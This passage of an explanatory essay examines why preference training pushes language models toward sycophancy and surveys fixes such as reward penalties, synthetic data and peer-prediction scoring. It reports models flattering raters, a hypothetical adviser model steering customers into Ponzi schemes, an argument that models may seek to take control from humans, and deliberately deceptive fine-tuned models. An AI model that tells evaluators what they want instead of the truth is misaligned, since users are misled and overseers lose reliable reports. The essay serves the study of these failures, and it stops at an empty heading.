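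This explanation of slanted news differs from the familiar one, that readers like to hear they are right. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a summary of the research for general readers, stresses that slant can arise without such readers or reporters with an agenda. The two explanations are hard to tell apart. In one survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with fewer than 15% of liberals. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. People would answer this way if they wanted comfort, but also if they wanted accuracy and judged each network by what they already believed.

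Evidence about how answerers behave has the same limitation. An account from 1938 describes newspaper editors in the American South who privately opposed lynching but almost always condoned it in their editorials, following the opinions of the readers they depended on for revenue. These editors hid their own view from an audience that disagreed, but the readers may have punished dissent because they hated it, not because they thought it was poor reporting.

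An adviser may lean towards the judge's opinion even when the two want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker, who can also reject them all. The adviser knows how good the projects are and cares about their benefits as much as the decision-maker does, but ignores the value of doing something else. When that alternative is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards projects that look better to the decision-maker, even if another project would be better for both. Economists call this pandering, and the adviser does it because recommending the better project risks a refusal.

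### When the judge expects pandering

In equilibrium, readers know that some of the agreement they hear is false, so they discount it. Hearing "yes" would raise their trust to 0.53 if they expected honesty, but it stays at 0.50 when they expect normal sources to misreport 21% of contrary evidence. Sources still pander, even though they gain no trust by agreeing. If they became more honest, readers would have reason to trust agreement again, and sources would again be tempted to pander.

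A suspicious judge may even admire dissent. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu consider a person who alone knows how accurate his information is. Someone with poor information has good reason to follow instructions, so defying them can make a person look capable. This helps to explain why some employees habitually contradict management, but it doesn't make their answers more honest, because a no-man who disagrees to look clever is ignoring the evidence just as a yes-man does.

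Suspicion of pandering deters it less when the judge scores the answer instead of the source. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers who expect enough pandering trust a source that agrees with them less than one that disagrees. But a plausibility score for "yes" cannot fall below the judge's prior, because an uninformative "yes" leaves the prior unchanged. If the judge starts out thinking "yes" is 70% likely, a "yes" scores at least 0.70, while an honest "no" from an answerer who is right 80% of the time scores only 0.63. The answerer therefore gains by always saying "yes", even if the judge knows it does this.

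Discounting can remove this gain only if the answerer is accurate enough for an honest "no" to score above the prior. The condition is

π / (1 − π) > (θ / (1 − θ))²,

which for a prior of 0.7 means an accuracy of more than about 84%. If the answerer is right 95% of the time, for example, an honest "no" scores 0.89. Once the judge expects it to misreport 24% of its contrary evidence, "yes" also scores 0.89, and it has no reason to misreport more. Below the threshold, a judge who gives honest probabilities has no way to make dissent pay.

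### A reward model does not become suspicious

A person who heard "yes" to every question would eventually stop treating it as information. A fixed reward model in RLHF lacks even this limited protection, because its score for a particular answer stays the same however often the language model gives that answer.

Suppose judges who saw mostly honest answers taught a reward model to give "yes" 0.90 and "no" 0.63 on questions of a certain kind. Suppose also that when the language model's evidence points to "no", it initially says "no" 90% of the time. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of "yes" by e^(0.27β). The trained model then says "yes" in 30% of these cases at β = 5, 62% at β = 10, and 96% at β = 20. By then a "yes" is nearly worthless as evidence, but the reward model still gives it 0.27 more than a "no", just as it did at the start of training.

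These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. In practice, developers can collect new labels on the trained model's answers and update the reward model.

Collecting new labels gives judges a chance to react, but they would first have to discover that the model agrees regardless of its evidence. A judge who sees two replies to one question is unlikely to notice this. Even a judge who knew would still favour agreement, because "yes" remains the more likely answer when neither reply carries any information.

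### Models that report what a human would believe

AI researchers reached a similar conclusion by asking what a model learns when people train it to answer questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera would show under each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans protect the diamond. Others let a thief replace it with a fake, or involve tampering with the camera, but the video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the system must account for the fake or the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

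The obvious solution is to ask it. Developers could add a second part, which the paper calls the reporter, that draws on those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on questions that people had answered after watching the videos and studying the plans. The paper describes two reporters that this training might produce:

- A direct translator takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms. If the diamond in the video is a fake, it answers that the diamond has gone.
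- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the same video and plan, and gives that as its answer. If the fake would fool a person, it answers that the diamond is safe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. Wherever people make a mistake, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces the mistake. Suppose people label 10,000 questions and get 100 of them wrong. A perfect human simulator will match all 10,000 labels, but a direct translator that always knows the truth will match only 9,900, because it answers those 100 questions correctly.

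If people made no mistakes, the two would tie, and the outcome would depend on which is easier to find in training. Christiano and colleagues think this could well be the human simulator. A powerful system might represent the world in far more detail than people do, for instance by tracking what occupies every point in space. Converting that into everyday terms like "diamond" and "robber" could then be more complicated than imitating how people reason about diamonds and robbers.

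The human simulator is like a yes man who repeats the boss's opinion, except that it predicts the judge's posterior, which is what the judge will believe after seeing the evidence, rather than the prior. If the video plainly shows a theft, the human simulator reports a theft, even to someone who was sure the vault was secure. It misleads only about things that people would get wrong from the video and the plan. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* jokes that a model with superhuman knowledge, asked for an important insight, would tell the questioner that all problems are the fault of people on the other side.

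Christiano and colleagues consider ways to favour the direct translator. One is to have a person tamper with the vault in ways that other people would miss, and to use that person's account as the label. The viewers' beliefs would then be wrong, so a reporter that copied them would score worse. But a reporter could also do well by drawing every conclusion that a very careful human might draw from the video and the plan. It would catch all the tricks that people can think of, but would still report that the diamond was safe if the tampering relied on physics that no human understands.

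The Alignment Research Center, which published the original paper, discusses another idea in *ELK prize results*. A human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a convincing fake, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that chooses at random among the possibilities a human would consider consistent with the video, so its answers vary without revealing what happened.

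The researchers look for the worst case and reject a training method as soon as they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is. The argument about wrong labels is stronger, because a reporter that copies the labellers' mistakes will match their labels better than one that doesn't.

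Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* illustrates the same difficulty with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can ask the candidates to explain their plans and choose the one that makes the most sense. But the child can't tell which plans are good, and may hire someone whose terrible plan sounds good. Cotra gives the name "Sycophants" both to candidates who will do anything to please the child and to AI models that pursue human approval. One of her examples is a financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers seem to make money, and so learns to put them into Ponzi schemes.

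Cotra's later essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* applies this to a hypothetical model called Alex that knows more than its evaluators. When the evaluators are wrong and Alex knows the right answer, giving it will predictably earn less reward than giving the answer they believe. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra argues that honesty can at best earn as much reward as telling evaluators what they want to hear, and only if training contains no case in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more.

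The essay also argues that such a model would understand its situation and eventually try to take control from humans. The incentive to agree requires much less, only a training process that makes high-scoring answers more frequent. The model doesn't have to understand its evaluators' psychology or intend to deceive them.

Cotra also reports that some researchers are more optimistic. They expect that a model rewarded for honest answers to questions people can check will also answer honestly when people are confused or mistaken, because answering every question honestly may be the easiest habit to learn. That could happen if developers reward only answers they can check. If they also reward answers for looking plausible, as they do when raters judge questions about diet or history, training rewards the model for answering dishonestly whenever the truth looks implausible to the rater.

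## Whether better labels can remove the incentive

Many researchers treat sycophancy as a flaw in the training data that developers could fix by collecting better labels. This view has more support than the argument so far may suggest. Raters favour agreement only mildly on average, and some groups hardly favour it at all. The same training that makes a model sycophantic on some questions also makes it more truthful on others.

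### How strongly raters favour agreement

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues tried to find out which qualities of a reply make raters prefer it. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that raters had compared in Bai and colleagues' project and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was funnier, more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the chance that a rater prefers a reply when the other features are equal.

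No single feature moved the chance that crowdworkers would choose a response by more than about 6 percentage points from an even 50%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

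An advantage of 6 points is small in a single comparison, but optimisation increases it. If raters choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time, a model that starts out giving both replies equally often will give the agreeing one 77% of the time after optimisation at β = 5.

The regression gave a single figure for users who were right and users who were wrong, although agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues separated the two cases in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They examined Bai and colleagues' data, votes from Chatbot Arena (a site where users compare two models' replies), and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. A language model graded each reply on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it.

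| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' project | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. In Bai and colleagues' data, the preference for agreement was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its voters favoured agreement with invalid claims of this kind by 23.4 points. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the reply that resisted the user, by 2.3 points.

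Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that developers should recruit more representative raters and reweight their data so that rewards for agreement are not concentrated in cases where users need correcting. They audited the labels but did not train a model on the repaired data.

### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira and colleagues worked out the condition under which a given reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for a reply that endorses it and 0 for a reply that doesn't. In the idealised form of RLHF,

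change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr),

where r is the reward, and the covariance and the average both run over the replies the model gave before training. The covariance is positive if the agreeing replies tend to have the larger values of e^(βr). If p is the share of replies that agreed before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting replies, the formula becomes

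p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Suppose a model initially endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the endorsement in 60% of comparisons, which makes its reward 0.41 higher. At β = 5, training raises the endorsement rate to 65%. If the initial rate were only 1%, training would raise it to 7%. The same rater preference therefore produces far fewer false endorsements in a model that reliably gives the correct answer before training.

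When optimisation is weak, only the average rewards matter, and agreement increases if agreeing replies have the higher average. Shapira and colleagues trace that difference back to the labels. Comparing two agreeing replies can't show whether agreement as such deserves more reward, so the relevant labels come from mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees and the other corrects. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is

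B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P(agreeing reply wins) / P(correcting reply wins)).

If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities exactly, agreeing replies have a higher average reward if and only if B is positive. If it can only approximate them, B has to exceed a margin that allows for the approximation error.

B can be negative even if agreeing replies usually win. For example, if 90% of the agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but B is −0.09. The few very bad replies lower B more than the rest raise it. Very weak training would make this model slightly less sycophantic. At β = 1, though, the same rewards raise its rate of agreement from 50% to 57%, because training makes the very bad replies rare and the other agreeing replies more common. A developer who audited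 the labels using B alone would wrongly pass them.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favor agreement by taking quiz questions with known answers and adding pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user asked whether the model was sure of its first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human preferences, then scored the replies.

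The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. It may be somewhat too high or too low as a measure of agreement alone, because the two sets of instructions also produced different styles and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some of the prompts are also odd, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

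The researchers then tested whether these rewards predicted behaviour. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts whose rewards favoured agreement and fell on the others. The replies used to sort the prompts came from a different model, so the result does not simply repeat the first measurement.

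This is the best evidence for fixing the labels. On most of the prompts, optimisation already pushed the model towards correcting the user. A developer who could reverse the reward on the rest would not need a new training method.

### Having someone else label the replies

One proposed repair is to change who labels the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and labels the replies. Their reasoning is that labellers favour replies they agree with, and whoever writes a prompt always holds the user's belief, while a separate labeller may not.

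To see what separate labellers would change, suppose that a rater who believes a false claim prefers the reply endorsing it 80% of the time, and that a rater who disbelieves the claim prefers that reply 20% of the time. The table gives the share of labels that favour the false reply.

| Who labels the replies | User believes the claim | User disbelieves the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 80% | 20% |
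| Someone else, when 30% of raters believe the claim | 38% | 38% |
| Someone else, when 60% of raters believe the claim | 56% | 56% |

With separate labellers, the user's opinion no longer affects the label, so the model stops learning to follow the user. But the label still depends on what the labellers believe. If 30% of them believe a false claim, the model learns to correct everyone, which is a clear improvement. If 60% believe it, the model learns to endorse the claim to everyone, including users who know it is false and would have rewarded the truth if they had labelled the replies themselves.

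The calculation leaves out any preference for supportive replies, which a separate labeller might also have. It also assumes raters do not treat the user's opinion as evidence.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures can't settle it either, because their datasets differ in topics, raters and instructions. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing it in an experiment with 266 misconceptions, because the crowd-workers who judged the replies were not the users who held the misconceptions. Five crowd-workers judged each pair of replies, and the researchers expected them to choose more reliably than the users would. The crowd-workers were less reliable on harder misconceptions, which fits the calculation if more of them believed those claims. But the experiment had no comparison group of users labelling their own prompts.

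### Telling judges to prefer the truth

Developers can also change the judge's instructions. Sharma and colleagues tried this with the reward model used to train Claude 2. Before each conversation, they inserted an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and compared the replies that different selectors picked.

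The reward model with the inserted request picked truthful replies somewhat more often than the ordinary version, but an idealised selector that always preferred a truthful reply did much better than both. On the hardest misconceptions, the selector's choices were sycophantic about 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for the ordinary reward model. Most of the improvement therefore required knowing which replies were true.

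Bad instructions can lead a judge to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring guides for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a language model as judge. They used 20 values selected as likely to cause trouble, and for each one they wrote a second guide that favoured its opposite.

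After 1,000 training steps, models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 37.9% for models trained with a neutral guide and 36.9% for models trained to favour the opposites. Better wording made a consistent but small difference, and more than a third of replies were still inappropriate. The experiment used an AI judge, so the effect might be larger or smaller with human raters. Instructions can stop a judge from rewarding agreement for its own sake, but the judge still cannot learn from them which claims are false.

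### Random errors and shared ones

The judge in the running example, who gives "yes" 0.90 and "no" 0.63, has made no mistake that cleaner labels could correct. Averaging the scores of a thousand such judges still gives 0.90 and 0.63, so the answerer still scores higher by saying "yes".

Taking a majority vote among more raters makes labels worse when most raters are wrong. Suppose that 60% of raters share a misconception and each chooses the reply that matches their own belief. A single rater endorses the misconception 60% of the time, a majority of five independently chosen raters 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If only 40% of raters shared the misconception, a majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time.

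Reward models usually learn from the proportion of raters who choose each reply, not from a majority vote. If raters tend to prefer the wrong reply, more labels only give a more accurate estimate of that preference. Removing random slips can make the result worse. If raters click the wrong button one time in ten, the misconception gets 58% of the labels instead of 60%. Eliminating those slips widens the reward gap between the two replies from 0.32 to 0.41. At β = 5, a model that began by giving both replies equally often would then repeat the misconception 88% of the time instead of 83%.

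*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a general formula for this kind of error. If something shifts a fraction f of the labels by δ, the average preference shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are. For instance, a 15-point shift in a fifth of the labels moves the average by 3 points. The paper is about raters under stress and its figures are illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies when raters hold a false belief.

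Raters who work together can also make a dataset look more informative than it is. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of raters in the same group. Their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Recruiting more varied raters would reduce this problem and could also reduce the share who hold a particular misconception, but it would do little about a belief that is common everywhere.

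Reweighting the data is also vulnerable to shared error. To find the comparisons in which users were wrong, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model judge whether each claim was valid. In two tests, its overall verdicts on replies matched people's about 92% of the time. But if the people and the model share a mistake, both will class the false claim as valid and agreement with it as appropriate, so the audit will leave those labels unchanged.

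### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the labels. On prompts where the user's stance is false, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses it:

corrected reward = r − λA, where λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀).

If this value of λ is negative, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. In the earlier example, where raters preferred the endorsement in 60% of comparisons, λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the reward gap. The model then endorses the false belief 20% of the time, the same as before training, so the penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but does not remove the sycophancy the model already had.

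Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the result of training as little as possible while keeping sycophancy from rising. They did not train a model with it, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

To use the penalty, a developer needs to know whether the reply agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. A language model can often detect agreement, although users may only imply their opinions. Knowing that the user is wrong requires verification. A developer who penalised all agreement instead would mark a model down for confirming that seven times eight is 56.

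A blanket penalty can still remove the incentive to agree. If the judge in the running example subtracts 0.27 from every "yes", both answers score 0.63, so the answerer gains nothing by following the judge's opinion. But like an employee on Prendergast's flat salary, it also gains nothing by being right.

A developer can always remove the gain from agreeing by making the reward uninformative, so the claim that only verification removes it is too strong. It is harder to remove the gain while still rewarding correct answers. Peer prediction is meant to do this by comparing answers with one another.

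### When the rater knows the answer

Sharma and colleagues warn that sycophancy may be difficult to eliminate with non-expert feedback, but they leave open whether experts would do better. Experts often would, although they reward agreement even more heavily than laymen do. Suppose an expert is 99% sure, with good grounds, that the answer is "yes", and the answerer is still right 80% of the time. The expert should then score "yes" at 0.997 and "no" at 0.04. This gives the answerer a strong incentive to say what the expert believes, but that belief is nearly always right.

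A pharmacologist who marks down a reply for giving a dangerous dose may be relying on the results of clinical trials. The better label then contains verification done by others, even if the pharmacologist looks nothing up while scoring the reply. The argument from shared error is too strong if such a label is counted as just one more opinion.

Expertise helps much less where nobody has checked the answer. A historian asked for the main cause of a war, or an economist asked about next year's inflation, may have a well-informed opinion but still be only 70% sure. The scores then return to 0.90 and 0.63. Experts can also share mistakes they learned from the same textbooks, which hiring more experts will not reveal. A developer who pays for expert labels would therefore benefit from asking what each label is based on, since an expert's title doesn't show whether it came from a trial result or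 a hunch.

### Training on examples with known answers

With synthetic training data, developers can verify the correct answers before anyone scores a reply. A developer takes a claim already known to be true or false, adds a user who believes or disbelieves it, and trains the model to answer correctly in both cases. Jerry Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy this way in 2023. They used simple templates and kept only the claims that the model already judged correctly, a filter that requires someone to know the facts.

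AI agents have since used the approach. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each problem. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. The rules prohibited them from copying answers from a stronger model or using test data.

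The target model for sycophancy was Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion parameters. The leading method made it less sycophantic on a test that the agents had never seen. In two runs that the researchers used to test parts of their system, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

The sycophancy measures differed in how far they relied on known answers:

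- One used quiz questions with reference answers and checked whether the model gave way to a user who suggested something else.
- Another checked whether the model's feedback on a text changed when the user claimed to like or dislike it. This needs no correct verdict on the text, because the user's taste should make no difference.
- A third used personal conflicts from an internet forum, where the right verdict is itself a matter of judgement.
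- The test that the agents never saw used questions with a false assumption built in, so its designers had to know that the assumption was false.

The researchers also inspected about 25 examples from each candidate test and rejected tests with inaccurate reference labels. Most of the evidence therefore comes from questions where somebody knew the answer, or where the measure didn't require a known answer. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that public tests or automated audits can measure.

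The researchers' own results show why that limit matters. In a further run, they accepted only unusually novel methods. The model trained with the winning method did better on the sycophancy tests the agents were trying to raise scores on, but in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor it was barely less sycophantic than the untrained model.

The training methods challenge the structural argument more than the tests do, because some of them need no answer key. Of the methods that the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. One recipe in their shared notes pairs a question with the same question under pressure from the user, and trains the model to give both times the answer it gives without pressure. Such training can reduce agreement with the user's stated view without anyone having to know whether the answer is correct.

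But training for consistency also preserves whatever the model would have said without pressure. If earlier training on human labels taught the model that milk causes osteoporosis, it will learn to repeat this firmly, even to a user who correctly objects. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that such training can entrench faults a model already has. For that reason, when their agents worked on all ten problems at once, they rejected any method that made one of the problems significantly worse.

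## Whether truth can be rewarded without checking answers

In the running example, the answerer gains by saying "yes" because the score depends on the judge's opinion and the answerer knows what that opinion is. A judge who can't check the answer could keep the opinion secret, or could leave it out of the score and compare the answer with other people's answers. Either change might reward honesty without anyone finding out which answers are correct.

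### Hiding the judge's opinion

In Prendergast's model, a boss does best to hide their own estimate from an employee until the employee has reported. *Why Yes Men* adds that, by the same logic, a boss who pays employees for agreeing with one another should stop them from discussing their estimates, leaving aside any benefits of teamwork.

Hiding the judge's opinion from the answerer works because that opinion is evidence about the truth. Suppose the answerer doesn't know which way the judge leans, starts out undecided, and then finds evidence for "no" that is right 80% of the time. The judge's leaning is right 70% of the time, so there is a 62% chance that the judge also leans towards "no". An honest "no" scores 0.90 if the judge agrees and 0.63 otherwise, which averages 0.80. A "yes" averages only 0.73. The judge still scores agreement higher, but the answerer's own evidence is now its best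 guide to the judge's opinion.

An honest answer is no longer the best way to earn reward once the answerer thinks the judge probably disagrees with it. The answerer can often guess the judge's view without any hint. Someone who knows that most people have heard that Salieri poisoned Mozart can guess what an unknown rater believes. A language model in training can learn even more, because the rewards for thousands of earlier answers reflect what raters tend to think, even if no rater states an opinion. Hiding the judge's opinion therefore does much more to stop answerers from catering to one judge's peculiar beliefs than to beliefs that most judges share.

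Developers can also hide the user's opinion from the model. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* cites work by Dubois and colleagues (2026), who recast a user's assertion as a neutral question, so that "Salieri poisoned Mozart" would become "Did Salieri poison Mozart?" This worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A model can't follow an opinion that isn't in its prompt, but it can still give the answer that most raters rewarded during training. The method also discards useful information when the user is well placed to know, as when someone who lives next door to a shop says it closes at six.

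### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction scores answers without using the judge's opinion. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) developed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for settings such as product reviews, where a website's operators want honest ratings but will never learn how good the product is.

Paying reviewers whenever their ratings match would create the same problem as a judge with a strong prior. If an eBay seller has an excellent record, a buyer who has a bad experience will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied. If the site pays for matching ratings, the unhappy buyer can expect to earn more by reporting a good experience.

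Miller and colleagues instead turn each rating into a forecast of another buyer's rating, and pay for the forecast's accuracy. In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. The chance that the next buyer has a good experience is therefore 71% after a good experience and 54% after a bad one. The site does this arithmetic, so a buyer's report of "bad" counts as a forecast of a 54% chance that the next rating will be "good". The buyer receives the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual next rating.

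This is a proper scoring rule, which means people get their highest expected score by giving the probabilities they believe. The table shows what a buyer who has had a bad experience can expect.

| Report | Chance of matching the next rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (honest) | 46% | −0.69 |
| "Good" | 54% | −0.75 |

The same method reverses the incentive in the running example. Suppose a second answerer, also right 80% of the time, answers the question independently. The first answerer, with evidence for "no", expects a score of −0.68 for answering "no" and −0.91 for answering "yes". A plausibility score would favour "yes", 0.90 to 0.63. Unlike the plausibility score, this method does not penalise an answer for being unexpected, because the forecast already accounts for the prior.

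The method requires the site to know how common each quality and each experience is, and the buyers to share those beliefs. Honesty is a buyer's best choice only if the next buyer is honest. If every buyer says "good" whatever happened, no buyer gains by being the first to answer differently, so this is also an equilibrium. Each buyer then receives log 0.71, or −0.34, which is more than the −0.63 that honest buyers average.

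### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, which works even if whoever runs it doesn't know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the other respondents will answer. The first part of the score is

log(share of people who gave the answer / average share predicted for it).

Suppose 30% of people give one answer, and respondents expected, on average, that 20% would. That answer scores log(30/20), or 0.41. The other 70% give the other answer, which respondents expected 80% to give, so it scores log(70/80), or −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than respondents expected.

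To see why this rewards honesty, suppose 30% of residents favour a new road in half of all towns, and only 10% do in the other half. Nobody knows which kind they live in, but each resident's own opinion is a clue. Someone who favours the road should be 75% sure of living in a 30% town, and so should predict 25% support. Someone who opposes it should predict 19%. In a 30% town these predictions average about 20%, which is too low because most residents oppose the road.

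Each resident can then work out the expected score for stating either opinion when everyone else is honest.

| Resident's real opinion | Score for stating it | Score for stating the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the road | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Opposes the road | 0.01 | −0.20 |

Both kinds of resident do better by being honest. The rule rewards people for stating the opinion they hold because holding an opinion gives them reason to think it is more common than other people expect. It doesn't simply favour minorities, since a supporter would score −0.66 in a town where 10% of residents are supporters.

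The second part of the score rewards respondents for predicting accurately, so that they don't invent their predictions. The guarantee of honesty also requires a very large number of respondents with the same prior.

### Training a model with the Bayesian Truth Serum

A language model can stand in for a crowd by answering the same question many times. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy collected 1,000 true/false questions and paired each with a statement of a user's opinion. They used 800 of these to train SmolLM3-3B, a model with three billion parameters. For each training question, the model wrote 64 replies, each with an answer and a guess at the percentage of people who would say "true". The researchers scored each reply against the others in its group, without using the correct answers, and training made high-scoring replies more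 frequent.

The model then answered 100 new questions, with and without the user's opinion. Adding the opinion changed 23% of its answers before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy when the opinion was included rose from 80% to 93%.

To find out what produced the improvement, the researchers trained the same model with other rewards.

| Reward | Change in answers that flip | Change in accuracy under pressure |
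|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 points | +13 points |
| Peer Truth Serum, which pays for matching another reply and pays more if the answer is rare | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays for matching without a premium for rare answers | +11 | −13 |
| The same, with the group's total payment fixed | 0 | −5 |
| Correct answers from a key | −18 | +17 |

Rewarding agreement alone did not help, although the robust version has the better theoretical guarantee for small groups. The researchers conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers matters most. When most replies agree with the user, an honest reply is rare and can receive a higher reward than the others.

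Another of their results doesn't fit this explanation. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions, which doesn't depend on the answer a reply gives, still cut flips by 14 points, and the researchers can't explain why. They also ran each experiment only once, and on three of the five models, the Bayesian Truth Serum hardly changed how often answers flipped on these questions. Training on synthetic examples with known answers reduced flips slightly further, to 1%, using about an eightieth of the compute. The experiment shows that a reward without an answer key can reduce sycophancy, but developers who have the answers would do better to use them.

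### Using a weak model to score stronger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to long written answers. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. If A is the answer under evaluation and B is the answer the expert has to predict, then

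score for A = log P(B, having read A) − log P(B).

If reading A raises the expert's probability for B from 5% to 20%, A's score is log 4, or 1.39. If reading A lowers the probability to 2%, the score is −0.92. The procedure repeats this for every pair of answers and every expert, then adds up the scores.

The method relies on an asymmetry between people who know more and people who know less, rather than on the expert deciding which answer is correct. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often predict where others will go wrong, but someone who got it wrong is unlikely to predict the solution.

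If all the models and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and prove a weaker result without it. Honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models and experts, with priors drawn independently from the same population, because a lie that exploits one expert's unusual beliefs gains little from the other experts.

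In the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's size. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, more than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge did. It had little effect on a model that had not been trained to deceive.

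The researchers also compared how well the two methods tell honest models from deceptive ones. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the expert was more than 100 times smaller than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, whereas a weak one has to rely on what it reads. This would make the weak expert's predictions depend more on whether the answers it reads are honest or deceptive.

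A weak expert did not always protect against organised deception. In tests with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models lost points when one of the four was deceptive but gained points when two or three were. A smaller expert protected better, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

Performance also varied by subject. Across subjects and models, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The method therefore worked worst on some of the questions that developers are least able to check.

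Choosing the right expert matters too. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. The researchers advise developers to test candidate experts on a small set of tasks with known answers. This is sensible, but it means developers still have to verify a few answers to choose the expert, then hope that it works as well on questions nobody can check.

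### When answerers coordinate

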